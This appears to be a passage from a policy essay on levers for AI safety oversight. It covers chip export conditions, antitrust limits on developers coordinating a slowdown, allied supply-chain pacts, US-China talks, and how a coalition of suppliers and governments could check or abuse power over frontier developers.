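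A law can bind all suppliers at once, so that none loses a customer to a less demanding rival. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments let a developer gather enough advanced chips for a frontier training run only if it accepts oversight. Nvidia could then enforce the condition without worrying about losing customers to AMD. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes adding basic safety and security conditions to official approvals for AI infrastructure. Those conditions would apply before a developer's data centre is built, but the developer might build in another country. Neither proposal is law in the United States.

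### What competitors may agree on

Developers face the same dilemma as the two investors, and competition law makes it harder for them to resolve. In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between rivals. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

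Officials were suspicious of calls for an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that large companies might use safety to keep smaller ones out. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made much the same objection. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

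Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they were probably thinking of different kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and a warning about a new jailbreak is similar. An agreement to release no new model before June is different. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see it as competitors restricting output. Good motives may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work.

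Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The department has invited them to raise concrete concerns and was reportedly considering new guidance. But a letter would not stop a customer or a smaller rival from suing. A slowdown is on much firmer legal ground if a law requires it, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

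### Chip-producing allies

Controlling the chip supply would require agreement among only a few countries. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each good under international nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Even for chip-design software, one of the less concentrated steps, three companies have 74% of the market, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the supply chain.

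Belfield would use this concentration to spread safety rules. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Governments would first give each chip an identity number and record its owner, and later add random audits. The incentive to comply is strong for a country with no chip industry, but much weaker for China, which is already turning down American chips to develop its own.

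Existing alliances have a different aim. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reports that they plan five working groups, including one on security and resilience. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* reports that the Netherlands, home of ASML, was expected to sign a week later with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. Taiwan, home of TSMC, was not among the first ten signatories.

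The declaration concerns theft, smuggling and dependence on China, and the reported terms place no obligations on American developers. Washington also wants its partners to choose between the United States and China. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft American letter telling 35 countries that they could not also join China's AI framework. Still, the working groups include many of the governments that a safety agreement on chips would need. One country, the United Arab Emirates, has already accepted security conditions in return for American technology.

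### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments each fear that showing restraint would benefit the other, so their talks have begun with risks that neither wants. In September they agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

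When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports as one of the main results of the trip. The reported results did not include inspections or limits on training. At the same summit Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before a trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.

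A simulation gives a small hint of what a wider deal might contain. *GPS-Bench* (2026) had AI agents play governments, chipmakers and developers in a dispute over export controls. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both the American and Chinese sides. When the rules required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions brought the two sides together, and their ideas included trading computing power for safety commitments. The deals excluded the most advanced chips. Language models playing states are weak evidence of what real states would do, but the two governments could at least discuss exchanging chips for safety commitments.

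### How levers help and weaken each other

One party's lever can strengthen another's. Amazon's warning to officials led to the Fable 5 order, and SoftBank's deadline gave the attorneys general more power over OpenAI. The records that cloud companies keep to comply with the new export rule could help a regulator notice an unreported training run. An investor without technical staff could make its payments depend on a regulator's findings.

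Other combinations work badly, such as a public stake with strict regulation, or sales milestones with a limit on pace. CNAS warns that a provider could become "too big to fail", which would weaken the government's power over it. That could happen if customers, agencies and lenders all came to rely on the same company.

Officials in the same government can also work against each other. According to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, Trump ordered a crackdown in November on companies suspected of smuggling Nvidia's chips to China, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the export rules, reportedly opposed it. A developer or supplier that gets different demands from two departments has good reason to delay complying.

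### When the coalition is the danger

If chip designers, cloud companies, investors and a government all act together, a developer has almost no other supplier or funder to turn to. The coalition could insist on an outside safety test, but it could equally insist on a model that spies on the government's critics or favours the companies' own products. The companies could also use the coalition to keep out new competitors, which Ferguson and Gomez fear would result from an antitrust exemption.

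One safeguard is to let the coalition stop a developer but not direct it. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could forbid an action but not run the state. Even a power to stop can become a power to direct, because whoever holds it can offer to lift the stop in return for something else. The paper therefore proposes a published list of actions that a supervisor may stop, a fast appeal, and an emergency stop that ends soon unless an independent body extends it. The coalition could also promise publicly to make no demands outside the list, giving the developer and its staff grounds to refuse any others.

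These limits would slow the coalition, and some emergencies leave only hours to respond. A single government could still act alone then, as Washington did in June.

A coalition that included only American allies would leave out most of the people whom advanced AI will affect. Belfield argues that a joint project by the United States and its allies could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single state or company. But if that project took over all frontier training, no rival developer would be left to expose its mistakes, and the project's members would control both the model and every lever over it.
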